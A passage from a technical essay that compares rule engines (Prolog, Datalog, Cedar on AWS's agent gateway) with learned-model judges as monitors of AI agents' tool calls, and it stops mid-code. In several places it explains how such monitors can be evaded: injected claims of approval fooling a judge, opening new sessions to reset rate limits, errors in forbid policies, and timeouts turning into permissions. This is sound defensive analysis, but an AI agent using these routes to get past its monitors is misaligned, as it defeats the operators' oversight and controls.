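Here `trusted` would have to be both above and below `suspect`. Each customer could be either trusted or suspect, and answer set programming would return both possibilities. A stratified engine rejects the rules when it loads them.

It also rejects some rules that do have a single answer. The previous section mentioned rules that check a plan by applying its actions one by one. Such a rule set needs a line stating that a condition F, such as "the account is frozen", carries over to the next step unless the action in between ends it:

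```
holds(F,T2) :- next(T1,T2), holds(F,T1), not ends(F,T1).
```

If the effect of an action depends on the situation, then `ends` depends on `holds`, and `holds` depends on the absence of `ends`. This isn't a real cycle, because the steps of a plan only run forward, but an engine that checks dependencies only by predicate name will treat it as one and reject the rules.

### Finishing is not finishing fast

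With 200 constants, a two-place predicate has 200², or 40,000, possible facts, and a four-place predicate has 200⁴, or 1.6 billion. If the rules stay the same and only the facts grow, checking time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of constants. If the rules can grow too, the worst-case time is exponential.

A binary counter shows how bad this can get:

```
count(0,0,0).
count(X,Y,1) :- count(X,Y,0).
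count(X,1,0) :- count(X,0,1).
count(1,0,0) :- count(0,1,1).
```

The engine derives one new fact per round and counts in binary from 000 to 111, which takes eight facts. A version with 40 digits needs 40 rules but produces about 1.1 trillion facts. At a million rounds a second, the check would take almost 13 days. A service that accepts rules from outsiders has to expect programs like this, although nobody would write one for a refund policy by accident. Biscuit, an access token that can carry Datalog rules, therefore caps each evaluation even though every evaluation would eventually end.

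The guarantee that a check will finish lets a reviewer estimate how much work it will take by reading the rules. The predicate `linked` takes one argument, so a million accounts yield at most a million conclusions. With semi-naive evaluation, the engine uses each conclusion once for every card record that leads to it, so the work grows in proportion to the records. If a Datalog check runs out of time, raising the limit or using a faster machine will eventually produce the answer, whereas nobody can be sure of that with a Prolog check.

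### New values remove the guarantee

The proof depends on n staying fixed, but arithmetic can increase n. With the `steps` rule from the previous section, forward chaining would keep adding larger distances forever. Compound terms such as `manager(manager(a))` can also keep it from finishing. Adding the condition `M < 10` to the `steps` rule restores the guarantee, because the distance can then take only 11 values.

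Some calculations are safe in a language that must always finish. A comparison such as `T > 500` only filters existing values. A function that creates values is also safe outside any cycle of rules, because the engine applies it to a finite number of inputs and never feeds the results back. Many engines support sums and counts on this basis. They evaluate them at a higher level, as they do with negation, because a total is wrong until every item is included.

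This weakens the earlier argument for Prolog, which used a $500 limit on the total price of a list of items. In Datalog, the monitor can turn the list into facts, one per item, and a rule at a higher level can add up the prices. Each fact needs a line number because Datalog treats facts as a set, which holds no duplicates. Without line numbers, two identical $300 pairs of shoes would count as one pair, and the purchase would be wrongly allowed.

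Many engines also let rules call *foreign functions*, which are code written in another language such as Python. These functions can create new values inside a cycle of rules, and if one hangs, the check hangs too. A function that reads the clock or a website may return something different next time, so repeating the check later may give a different result. Some engines add compound data types that make the language Turing-complete again. A product that is "based on Datalog" may therefore not guarantee that a check will finish. A buyer has to find out whether any cycle of rules can create values, and whether every function the rules call is certain to return.

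### From Datalog to Cedar

Datalog came into use for access control in the early 2000s, when organisations wanted to base decisions on each other's signed statements. Binder, a 2002 language from Microsoft, added "says" to Datalog, so that a library could lend to anyone whom a particular university says is a student. SecPAL, also from Microsoft, used statements close to English that were translated into Datalog, and restricted their form so that every query would end.

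Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, place Cassandra in the same family. Its users could add arithmetic, set operations and other extensions, but its worst-case running time was exponential. The same is true of Rego, the Datalog-based language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source rule engine. Typical Rego policies run in polynomial time, but small changes to a policy can slow it down unexpectedly. Rego's documentation suggests that policy authors keep to a "linear fragment" but, according to Cutler and colleagues, does not define it precisely. Rego also has no built-in "allow" or "deny", so each policy author chooses how to represent them, and readers must work out that choice.

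Cedar, which AWS developed, takes away much more. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids. It names the principal (whoever is making the request), the action and the resource it applies to, and may add conditions:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { resource in Group::"fraud_linked" };
```

Policies cannot refer to each other or use recursion or general loops. Most operations take constant time, so decision time is usually proportional to the size of the policies, and at worst to the square of that size. These restrictions also let tools compare two policy sets automatically, which no tool can do for all Datalog programs.

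Cedar's `in` operator is the only part of the language that handles chains of unlimited length. Cedar arranges users, groups and resources in a hierarchy, where a user can belong to a team that belongs to a larger team. The hierarchy must not contain cycles. Each member comes with a complete set of its ancestors, so the engine can test `in` by checking that set instead of searching the hierarchy.

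The engine can evaluate the policies in any order, because the order doesn't change the result under default deny and deny-overrides. A policy that stops with an error, such as reading an attribute that doesn't exist, does not count as satisfied, so an error in a forbid policy can let a request through. An optional validator catches most such errors before anyone uses the policy.

A large company might have a million policies, and Cedar avoids evaluating them all. It indexes each policy by the principal and resource that the policy names, using "any" where it names none. For each request, Cedar fetches the policies indexed under every pair that combines the principal, one of its ancestors or "any" with the resource, one of its ancestors or "any". If the principal has three ancestors and the resource has two, that takes 5 × 4 = 20 lookups, however many policies there are. The method does not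 help with policies that name neither a principal nor a resource.

### How fast Cedar is

Cutler and colleagues used three applications to compare Cedar with Rego and with OpenFGA, an open-source language modelled on the system that manages permissions for Google's cloud products. The first application imitates Google Drive, where access to a folder extends to everything inside it and members of a group inherit the group's access. The second imitates GitHub, with teams, organisations and several levels of permission on each code repository. The third is a to-do app whose users share lists with teams. For each data set size, they generated 200 random data sets, ran 500 random requests against each one, and checked that all three engines gave the same answers.

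Averaged over the sizes tested, Cedar's median decision was 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA's and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego's. The Drive example shows how the times grew, in microseconds:

| | Median, 5 users, groups, documents and folders each | Median, 50 each | Slowest 1% of requests begin at, 50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 | under 10 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | 3,012 |
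| Rego | 76 | 676 | 1,933 |

The comparison probably overstates Cedar's advantage. All three applications depend on following chains of membership. Rego did this during the timed decision, using a library function for searching graphs, while Cedar looks up ancestors in sets built beforehand. The timings also exclude loading data. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales far better if the application works out the chains in advance, and that OpenFGA's in-memory storage is meant mainly for debugging. Most of the team worked at AWS. The test with 50 users represents only a small company.

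Selecting the relevant policies had mixed results. When the team stored each permission as a separate policy, selection made decisions 10 to 18 times faster. The median decision with this setup was about 18% faster on the GitHub example than in the ordinary version, which keeps permissions as data, but 94% slower on the Drive example.

The difference between a check that takes 5 microseconds and one that takes 700 hardly matters for an AI agent, because a language model often takes seconds to choose an action. The better argument for Cedar is that its checks barely slowed as the data grew.

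### What Cedar cannot express

Cedar cannot express `linked` because following shared cards to any distance takes recursion, and a Cedar policy can only look a fixed number of steps along a chain of attributes. The hierarchy cannot replace recursion here because a and b each share a card with the other, which makes a cycle. For the same reason, Cedar cannot express Palumbo and colleagues' example of an email that depends through several steps on a document an attacker wrote. Recursive Datalog can express both in two rules.

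Cedar also limits searching to membership tests on sets and the hierarchy. A policy can test whether a request includes a gift card, but it cannot add up the prices of a variable number of items. The shop can limit the total only if the request includes it as a number.

### Cedar at Amazon's gateway

AWS's gateway for agents restricts policies further. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the gateway generates a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools, and every policy must fit it. A policy can refer to the caller's identity, the tool and the arguments of the call, but its author cannot define new kinds of entity, such as customer accounts or fraud groups. The `fraud_linked` policy above would therefore be invalid there. The shop could list the linked accounts by name in a policy, but would have to rewrite it after every fraud report.

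The source of each value matters as much as its type. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that a customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, whereas the model supplies the arguments of a tool call. One of the post's example policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which it reads from those arguments. If the agent got the date wrong, or an attacker persuaded it to change the date, a late refund could go through unless the refund tool looked up the order itself. A limit on the refund amount is safer, because the tool pays out the same number that the policy tests.

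The gateway also uses the policies before any call. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out those that the policies would always forbid, so they never appear in the model's input.

Standard Cedar evaluates each request alone, so it cannot express a limit such as "no more than $5,000 in transfers per hour". In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose policies can refer to earlier tool calls and their results. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an agent that may sell shares only if someone approved the same sale within the previous hour. These checks still finish because the history is finite, but InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that their running time can depend on the history's length. Dogwood policies also lose Cedar's automatic analysis, which is AWS's stated reason for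 making Dogwood a separate language. On the gateway, AWS allows up to 25 such policies per policy engine, with up to three history operators in each and a window of at most 24 hours.

A policy check that always finishes can still fail to enforce a limit over time. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once, under a cap of $5,000. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word so that the policy adds up requests instead makes it refuse the third. The history the policy checks also covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so AWS warns that a new session restarts the count. A refund agent limited to three refunds an hour could make three more by opening another session.

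Since June 2026, policies can also use results from Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's filters for harmful content, leaks of sensitive data and *prompt injection* (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads). According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the filters check the inputs of tool calls and the outputs of agent actions. A rule can refuse a call that a filter has flagged, but the refusal is only as reliable as the filter.

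### The objection from outside code

The complaint that restricted languages push hard conditions into outside code applies to Cedar's version of the fraud rule. Somebody has to write a program that follows the shared cards and puts the linked accounts into `fraud_linked`, and that program determines what counts as a link and how far links extend.

AWS's gateway provides a place for such code. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an *interceptor*, a program that receives each tool call before the Cedar engine does and can add information to it. A shop's interceptor could look up the account and add the result as an argument for the policy to test. But the interceptor can be written in a general programming language, so it can loop forever or return a wrong result, and Cedar's guarantee covers only the policy evaluation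 that follows.

The objection is strong against Cedar but much weaker against Datalog, which can keep the link rule, the $500 total and the exception for approved refunds inside the rule set. A Datalog monitor needs outside code to fetch the records and turn lists into facts, but a Prolog monitor must fetch its records too. Prolog still has the advantage for conditions that need unlimited arithmetic or deeply nested data, and for plans in which an action's effect depends on the situation, but few refund policies contain any of these.

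A shop that wants Cedar at the gateway can also combine it with Datalog. A Datalog engine computes `linked` whenever the card or fraud records change, and the only outside code left is the interceptor's lookup of the stored result. The fraud rule stays in two lines that compliance staff can read. The drawback is that the gateway will still release a refund to account a after a new fraud report until the stored result is updated.

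## The case for a learned model as judge

Prolog, Datalog and Cedar all require somebody to write the conditions down in advance. Suppose the shop also wants its agent to offer a goodwill payment when a customer has a reasonable complaint. A birthday cake that arrives a day late deserves compensation. A paperback usually doesn't, unless the customer needed it for an exam that morning. Somebody can add rules for the cake and the exam, but another customer will have a case those rules don't cover, such as a late order for a wedding. No finite list of conditions defines words such as "reasonable", "harmful" and "sensitive", and people apply them by looking at the whole situation.

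A language model can also read the complaint, the order and a policy in ordinary English together, and give a verdict on a case that nobody foresaw. It can take account of the setting too. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical chatbot that may need to refuse sexual content but still has to discuss anatomy, where a list of banned words would block both.

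### Can any specification capture "harm"?

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no amount of effort would complete the list. Let O be the truth about a concept such as harm, and S the specification that a system works from. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain O is at the outset. The mutual information I(O;S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's claim is that for any external concept that is ambiguous or depends on context,

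I(O;S) < H(O).

By definition, I(O;S) equals H(O) − H(O|S), where H(O|S) is the uncertainty that remains once the specification is known. The inequality is therefore equivalent to H(O|S) > 0, which means that the specification leaves something undecided. Young derives it from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. But that theorem shows only that the specification contains no more information about harm than the material behind it. A strict gap also requires the assumption that this material already left some doubt about what counts as harm. Few people would dispute that assumption, but the result depends mostly on it.

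The inequality does not hold for a payment limit. Let O be whether a refund exceeds $500, and suppose half of all refunds do, so that H(O) is 1 bit. A rule that compares the amount with 500 is always right, so it removes the whole bit and the two sides are equal. "More than $500" is unambiguous once the shop has settled details such as whether postage counts, so Young's argument is no reason to avoid rules for payment limits, shared cards or approvals.

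The result also gives no reason to prefer a learned judge. Young notes that it holds for any learning algorithm and any amount of data, so a model trained on a million examples of harm would fall short too. Young's remedy is hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does.

Young also proposes the ratio I(O;S)/H(O) as a measure of how much of a concept a system captures, which is more useful for choosing between judges and rules. Suppose half of all complaints are reasonable. A judge that classifies 90% of each kind of complaint correctly has a ratio of 0.53, while a rule set that classifies 80% of each kind correctly has a ratio of 0.28. The theorem shows only that neither can reach 1, so finding out which comes closer requires testing.

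### How learned judges reach a verdict

The simplest learned judge takes a policy and a conversation as text and returns a verdict. Hoover and colleagues built DynaGuard this way, partly in response to a case in which Air Canada had to honour refunds its chatbot had wrongly offered. Judges trained on fixed categories such as violence or hate speech have no category for an unauthorised refund. DynaGuard returns "pass" or "fail" and can explain a failure so the chatbot can correct its answer.

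On 543 test conversations, with rules that did not appear in training, the largest version of DynaGuard reached an F1 score of 0.73. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from 2024, reached 0.70, and LlamaGuard 3, a judge built around fixed categories, reached 0.13. Newer models would probably do better. The errors are more informative than the scores. The model on which DynaGuard is based became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. To get reliable labels for their training data, Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o judge one rule at a time. Some hard cases also required counting, which a rule engine would do correctly every time. One policy, for example, was to transfer customers to a person once they had said "representative" four times.

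*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks an agent's actions as well as its statements. The system receives the safety requirements, a description of the agent, the user's request and a log of the agent's reasoning and proposed action. A language model plans the check and writes a short program to carry it out. The program outputs 0 to allow the action or 1 to deny it, with reasons.

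Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent with four language models on 316 requests for hospital data and 200 web tasks. Doctors, nurses and administrators may each see different hospital records, and the web tasks were subject to six rules, such as "nobody under 18 may book a hotel". GuardAgent was right on 98.4% to 99.1% of the hospital requests and 83.5% to 93.0% of the web tasks. The same models judging directly, without the program, scored 92.1% to 98.4% and 76.5% to 82.5%. In one case, a model judging directly added the diagnosis database to the list that nurses may see and approved a request it should have refused.

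With GPT-4, GuardAgent scored 90% on the web tasks and blocked no permitted action, but it missed 20 of the 100 violations, an important kind of error that the average doesn't show. A rule engine could apply all six rules exactly if it had the right facts. The hard part is recognising that a task falls under a rule, and GPT-4 had the most trouble with a broad rule about films, music and video. Xiang and colleagues also report poor results for "hardcoded safety rules", but these were instructions in the agent's own prompt, so the results are not evidence about rule engines.

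Kumar, Tripathy and colleagues, in *InfrastructureSentinel*, place a "guardian" model at four points in the work of agents that manage data centres. It examines the user's message, the agent's planned tool calls, each call just before it runs, and the result afterwards. At the first point, for example, it returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a confidence score and its reasoning. The policies are in plain English, so an auditor can write them without learning a rule language. Detection rates varied widely by type of attack:

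| Attack or violation | No guard | One model filtering requests | Guardian model at four points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the user's message | 5% | 60% | over 90% |
| Instructions hidden in other text | 2% | 25% | over 85% |
| Malicious tools | 10% | 15% | over 88% |
| Malicious commands | 15% | 50% | over 76% |
| Breaches of policies that depend on context | 0% | 20% | over 50% |

The guardian wrongly blocked fewer than 10% of legitimate requests. Kumar and colleagues give no sample sizes, so it is hard to tell how reliable these figures are. The lowest rate is for policies that depend on the time, the user's role or the state of the system. Their example of such a policy allows deletions of more than 1 GB only at weekends, which a rule engine could check from the size and the date.

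### Misled judges and silent rules

Advocates of rules object that a learned judge reads text an attacker may have written. A customer can add "your supervisor has already approved this" to a complaint, and a model may treat this as true. A rule engine takes `approved` from the shop's own records, so the sentence has no effect. Accuracy on a test set is also an average, and an attacker will look for the cases where the judge is wrong. An attacker can also keep trying. If a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly releasing a payment each time, and its errors are independent, someone who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

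A judge can make mistakes even without an attacker. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) studies a guard model that handles a queue of requests, such as file deletions or refunds, with its own earlier decisions in context. A run of correct approvals can lead it to release an item it should withhold, such as a file under a legal hold. Hiding the earlier decisions would remove the precedents, but also some of the context that makes a judge useful.

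Changing the policy is also less reliable with a learned model. When the shop lowers a limit in a rule set, the engine applies the new limit at once. According to *SingGuard* (2026), guard models often learn to associate surface features of a text with fixed labels, so a new policy in the prompt may not change the verdict. *SingGuard* addresses this by training its model on the same content under different policies, with the correct answer worked out separately for each.

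Defenders of learned judges reply that rules fail without warning on cases no one wrote down. If a fraudster opens a new account with a new card, the engine finds no link to fraud, whichever default the monitor uses, and permits the refund with a derivation that looks correct. A learned judge with access to the conversation might detect that the customer cannot say what they bought.

This is a good reason to add a judge but a poor one to remove the rules. If the monitor releases a refund only when both the rules and the judge allow it, an attacker who fools the judge still cannot get a refund that the rules forbid. However, the shop will also refuse honest customers whom the judge wrongly rejects.

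### Rules with learned parts

Some systems combine the two more closely. ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extracts logical rules from policy documents and checks an agent's actions against them. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues report in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) that ShieldAgent arranges the rules in "probabilistic rule circuits", which combine logic with probabilities, and that its rule recall is 90.1%. It therefore misses roughly one relevant rule in ten without warning, so someone still has to compare the extracted rules with the documents.

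Another option, which AWS's gateway already offers through its content filters, is to write the rules by hand and let a model supply some of the facts:

```
deny_refund(X) :- asks_refund(X), forged_receipt(X).
```

Here a classifier determines from the receipt whether `forged_receipt(X)` is true. The other facts come from the shop's records, so a customer who fools the classifier about a receipt still cannot hide a shared card.

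A classifier usually returns a probability, though, while an ordinary Datalog fact is either true or absent. A threshold can convert one to the other, but it discards information. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is about to send an outside service some text based on two messages. A classifier gives the first message a 45% chance of containing confidential information and the second a 25% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the engine treats both as harmless and lets the agent send the text. Yet the chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

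### A bound that needs no independence

Suppose a refund depends on two learned conditions: whether the receipt is genuine, which the classifier gets wrong 2% of the time, and whether a photo shows real damage, which it gets wrong 3% of the time. Out of 10,000 requests, 200 have a receipt error and 300 have a photo error. The number with at least one error depends on how much the two groups overlap:

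| Overlap | Requests with at least one error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every receipt error comes with a photo error | 300 | 3% |
| The errors are independent | 494 | 4.94% |
| The errors never occur together | 500 | 5% |

If both conditions, the rules and the other facts are right, the verdict is right. So at most 5% of verdicts can be wrong, whatever the correlation, because P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which is never more than P(A) + P(B).

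Independence makes little difference here, but it can matter a great deal when several safeguards would all have to fail for an error to get through. Suppose a tool for removing personal data misses something in 10% of files, and an agent runs it twice on the same file. If the failures were independent, the chance that both runs fail would be 1%. But the tool will probably miss the same name both times, so the real chance may still be 10%.

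Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute such bounds for whole Datalog derivations. In their main example, an agent redacts file a, combines it with file b and sends the result to an outside company. File a has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file b has a 20% chance, and redaction fails 10% of the time. The outgoing file is sensitive if b is sensitive, or if a is sensitive and the redaction failed. The chance that a is sensitive and the redaction failed is at most 10%, the smaller of the two probabilities. Adding the 20% for file b gives an upper bound of 30%. If the three events were independent, the probability would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018, or 27.2%. A monitor that blocks at 30% would therefore block the file if it used the bound, but allow it if it assumed independence.

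A program can find the exact worst case by assigning a probability to every combination of true and false facts and searching for the assignment that makes a violation most likely. There are 2^n combinations of n facts, so this soon becomes too slow for a monitor. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. This drops some constraints, so the computed risk can be higher than the true worst case but never lower, and the monitor may block more than necessary.

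Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs of AI agents. On command-line tasks with a 50% threshold, it blocked every run whose worst-case risk was too high and no others. Sampling under an assumption of independence caught only 70% of those runs, as did rounding each probability to true or false. Each check took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. However, they generated the error rates at random and took the exact worst case as the right answer. The tests therefore show that the shortcut comes close to the exact bound on short runs, but not how many real leaks it would prevent.

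The guarantee also depends on accurate error rates, which are estimated from trials. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes in 100 trials could have a true error rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence. More seriously, Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot influence the errors. A fraudster who learns to make convincing fake receipts could raise the 2% error rate to 60%, and the 5% bound would no longer hold. In long tasks, the worst-case risk can also climb towards 100% as uncertain facts accumulate. The method therefore suits short derivations and classifiers that attackers cannot easily fool, which excludes many of the cases where people want a judge.

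### What the task has already done

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, criticise runtime rule systems because standing rules define what is forbidden, but most contain no record of which steps of the current task are finished, blocked or cancelled. For example, a customer might ask about a refund that has already gone through, and the agent might pay it again. If the account has no link to fraud and the amount is under the limit, a rule set that examines each payment alone allows both. Zhang and colleagues grant that some systems do use the history of the run. A Datalog rule could also refuse the second refund if the monitor supplied a fact such as `refunded(order)`. The criticism is therefore about which facts the engine receives, and someone has to think of those facts in advance.

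Bensalem and colleagues describe a related problem with checks that run only once. They imagine a care robot told to visit three rooms. Its plan complies with every policy, but one room turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure. Neither a judge nor a rule engine could have detected this from the plan, so the robot needs another check when it acts.

In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, a language model turns the user's instructions into a list of steps and the order they must follow. A step counts as done only when a receipt proves that it ran. They then measured how often an agent completed a simulated ten-step project without a single mistake, with 128 projects for each figure:

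| What the agent, Qwen3-235B, received | Without step-by-step reasoning | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, with wrong actions blocked | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, the agent sometimes repeated a finished step even though its checklist marked the step as done. Blocking worked better because it did not depend on the agent complying.

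Blocking depended on a model that matched each request to a step. When another model reworded the requests, matching accuracy fell from 100% to about 98%, but success with blocking fell from 100% to 78%, because one wrong match can make a whole project fail. Blocking did worse still on a benchmark where the agent has to recognise from free text when to act. There, a smaller agent scored 63% with the conversation alone and 72% with a record of its outstanding tasks, but 55% when the system enforced the model's judgement.

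Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement helps when the recorded state is enough to determine the answer, and can do harm when the answer requires judgement. The shop's payment records show whether it has already refunded an order, so the monitor can safely block a second refund. Whether a complaint is reasonable is a matter of judgement, and when the model is in doubt, the shop would do better to pass the case to staff.

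## Setting limits, and what an unfinished check should mean

All three kinds of check need a limit. A Prolog query can run forever, a Datalog query can run for days, and a request to a learned judge can hang on a network fault. Whoever sets up the monitor has to choose what to count, how much of it to allow, and what happens to an action when its check reaches the limit. With the refund rules, allowing the action when its check is unfinished can pay a fraudster.

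### What a limit can count

SWI-Prolog can cap the number of *inferences*, or steps, in a query. SWI-Prolog's *Meta-Call Predicates* defines an inference as a call to a predicate or a return to one after backtracking. A predicate written in another language, such as C, counts as one inference however long it runs, so sorting a million prices can add no more to the count than looking up one fact. The cap applies to each solution separately. If a rule retrieves linked accounts one at a time and rejects each in turn, the count restarts every time, so the cap should cover the whole query, not just one condition inside it.

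A depth limit caps how deeply calls can nest. This works for the refund to account a. Prolog goes back and forth between a and b until it reaches the limit, then backtracks, tries `shares_card(b,c)` and finds the proof. For the honest couple, it finds no proof and reports only that it reached the limit. A depth limit also doesn't usefully bound the running time. If three honest accounts all share one card, Prolog can go from each account to either of the other two, so a limit of 50 levels leaves about 2^50 paths to try, more than a quadrillion.

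A depth limit doesn't stop a loop that stays at the same depth. SWI-Prolog's built-in `repeat` succeeds every time the search returns to it, without going deeper, so `repeat, approved(a)` runs forever if nobody has approved `a`. The manual suggests replacing such built-ins with equivalents written in Prolog, whose recursion the limit can detect.

A clock limit covers work that a step count leaves out, but its results depend on the machine. If a check takes 0.9 seconds at night and 1.1 seconds at noon, a one-second limit gives the same customer a decision at night and none at noon. In *backtrackable call_with_time_limit/2*, Dechter (2015) asked other SWI-Prolog users about time limits. Markus Triska recommended counting inferences because the results are much more reproducible. Jan Wielemaker, SWI-Prolog's main developer, agreed for plain Prolog code but preferred a clock for code that uses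 the network or does expensive work in C.

Time limits are also imprecise. According to SICStus Prolog's *Meta-Call with Limit on Execution Time*, limits are set in milliseconds but are usually precise to no better than several tens of milliseconds. On Unix, the timer measures the program's processor time, so time spent waiting for a database barely counts. In *`call_with_time_limit/2` Not Enforcing Time Limit as Expected*, a post on the SWI-Prolog forum, a user describes two tests in which the limit did not seem to work, one with a goal that only sleeps and one with a heavy computation. Before relying on a limit, an operator should test it on a query that is certain to exceed it.

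A memory cap stops a search that builds ever larger terms, such as the endless chain of managers, but not a loop that keeps reusing the same memory. Tabling makes the cap more important because it stores every answer. According to SWI-Prolog's *Tabled execution (SLG resolution)*, the stored answers do not update automatically when the facts change. A shop that keeps its tables between checks could therefore miss a new fraud report.

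Some of these caps may be off by default. In the code sandbox described in Pydantic's *Resource Limits*, caps on memory and duration apply only if somebody sets them. The sandbox always caps recursion, at 1,000 levels by default.

### Rounds and facts in Biscuit

A Datalog engine works in rounds and adds facts as it goes, so it can count both. Biscuit (2021), a Haskell library for the access token mentioned earlier, allows 1,000 facts, 100 rounds and 1,000 microseconds by default. On the shop's data, each cap would stop a different kind of check. A chain of 150 accounts, each sharing a card only with the next, produces few facts but takes about 150 rounds, because each round extends the link by one account. A single card shared by 5,000 accounts takes a few rounds but can produce 5,000 conclusions. A rule that combines several large tables could reach the time limit in its first round.

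In version 6.0.0 of Biscuit's Rust library, the time spent deriving facts counts against the time allowed for the final checks. During those checks, the library reads the clock only after each query returns, so one slow query can overrun the limit. The library's tests raise the limit to 10 seconds because, according to a comment, the service that runs them uses a "cheap" machine. A limit of a few milliseconds can therefore reject valid requests on slow hardware.

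### Estimating the cost in advance

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, uses rules to check changes to its configuration. A rule might require the number of copies of a program to stay between a minimum and a maximum. The rules are written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), whose expressions, like Datalog programs, cannot run forever.

Kubernetes measures CEL rules in cost units that do not depend on the hardware or how busy it is, so the same rule on the same data always uses the same number of units. A simple comparison uses 1 unit, and writing out a list uses at least 40. Searching text for a pattern uses the length of the pattern multiplied by the length of the text. Computationally heavy built-in functions therefore use more units on larger inputs, which corrects the main fault of SWI-Prolog's step count.

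The Kubernetes code package *k8s.io/apiserver/pkg/apis/cel* sets a budget of 1,000,000 units for one evaluation, or roughly 0.1 seconds. All the evaluations for one custom object together may use 10,000,000 units, or about a second. If a rule exceeds its budget, the server stops it and returns an error.

The server also estimates the worst case for some rules before it accepts them. For example, a rule that two lists must have no item in common requires comparing every item in one with every item in the other. Two lists of 100 items each need up to 10,000 comparisons, while two lists of 10,000 items each need up to 100 million, ten times the larger budget. Without a declared maximum length, the estimate has to allow for very long lists. Kubernetes (2022) therefore recommends declaring a maximum size for every list, map and piece of text, and adds that rules which pass the estimate rarely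 reach the limit when they run.

The estimates can be far too high. Speed (2024), in *Exceeded Your Validation Cost Budget*, discusses fairly simple rules that the server rejected because their estimated costs were more than 100 times the budget. Red Hat describes a fault in which the estimator ignored the declared maximum length for one type of field. These errors take up some of a developer's time, but they appear before the rule is in use, when no customer is waiting for a decision.

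Run-time metering can be wrong too. In a GitHub discussion, a contributor expected the 10,000,000-unit budget to allow 28 authorization checks at 350,000 units each, but a test with 29 did not reach the limit. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs for its users, charges for each operation in "gas". If a program runs out of gas, the network undoes its changes but keeps the fee.

### What a program gets back at the limit

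Prolog systems differ in what they do when a program reaches a limit. YAP's *call_count/4* raises an exception when a counter of calls reaches zero. ECLiPSe's *timeout* requires the programmer to name a second goal to run if time expires, and so to decide what an unfinished check should mean. A time limit of 0 turns ECLiPSe's timer off, so an operator who enters 0 to be strict gets no limit.

| System and limit | What happens at the limit |
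|---|---|
| SWI-Prolog, depth | the call succeeds and returns `depth_limit_exceeded` |
| SWI-Prolog, inferences | the call succeeds and returns `inference_limit_exceeded` |
| SWI-Prolog, time | the call raises the exception `time_limit_exceeded` |
| SICStus Prolog, time | the call succeeds and returns `time_out` |
| YAP, number of calls | the call raises the exception `call_counter` |
| ECLiPSe, time | the system stops the goal and runs the one the programmer named |

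When a Prolog call "succeeds", the rule that made it goes on to its next condition. Three of the six calls succeed when they reach the limit, so whoever writes the rule has to check the returned value to find out whether the search finished.

### How an unfinished search becomes a permission

Suppose the shop's programmer limits the search for fraud links to 10,000 steps and remembers to look at the returned value, R:

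```
linked_within(X) :-
    call_with_inference_limit(linked(X), 10000, R),
    R \== inference_limit_exceeded.
```

The last line requires that R is not the limit message. It looks prudent, because it accepts a link only if the search really found one. The shop then uses `linked_within` in place of `linked` in its rule for refusing refunds. Without tabling, the search for account a goes back and forth between a and b until it has used its 10,000 steps, and the rest follows:

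```
linked_within(a)        fails, because the search reached its limit
deny(refund(a))         fails
not deny(refund(a))     succeeds
allow(refund(a))        succeeds
```

The shop pays an account that is two cards away from a known fraudster. Negation as failure treats "no proof found in 10,000 steps" as "no proof exists", so the monitor receives the same permission it would receive for a clean account.

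If the programmer had left out the last line, every search that reached the limit would count as a link. The shop would refuse refunds to both a and the honest couple. That error is safer in this rule, but in a rule that checks for a manager's approval, the same omission would treat requests as approved when no manager had approved them.

Treating an unfinished search as a "no" can create a permission that a complete search would rule out if an odd number of "not"s stands between the search and the permission. If the number is even, the shop can only lose a permission it should have had.

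Grosof and Swift (2013) report in *Radial Restraint* that the main approach in practice is to set a timeout or a depth bound and treat anything the system has not inferred within that limit as false. They point out that the results also depend on the engine's code and on the session. If the shop upgraded its engine, some refunds could get a different verdict even though no rule or fact had changed.

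Default deny does not help, because the engine has derived a permission. Deny-overrides can fail in the same way. If a monitor finds a permission but has to stop its search for a denial early, it will release the action unless it is configured to treat an unfinished search differently from a completed search that finds none.

### Stopping with an error

One remedy is to raise an exception at the limit:

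```
finished(G) :-
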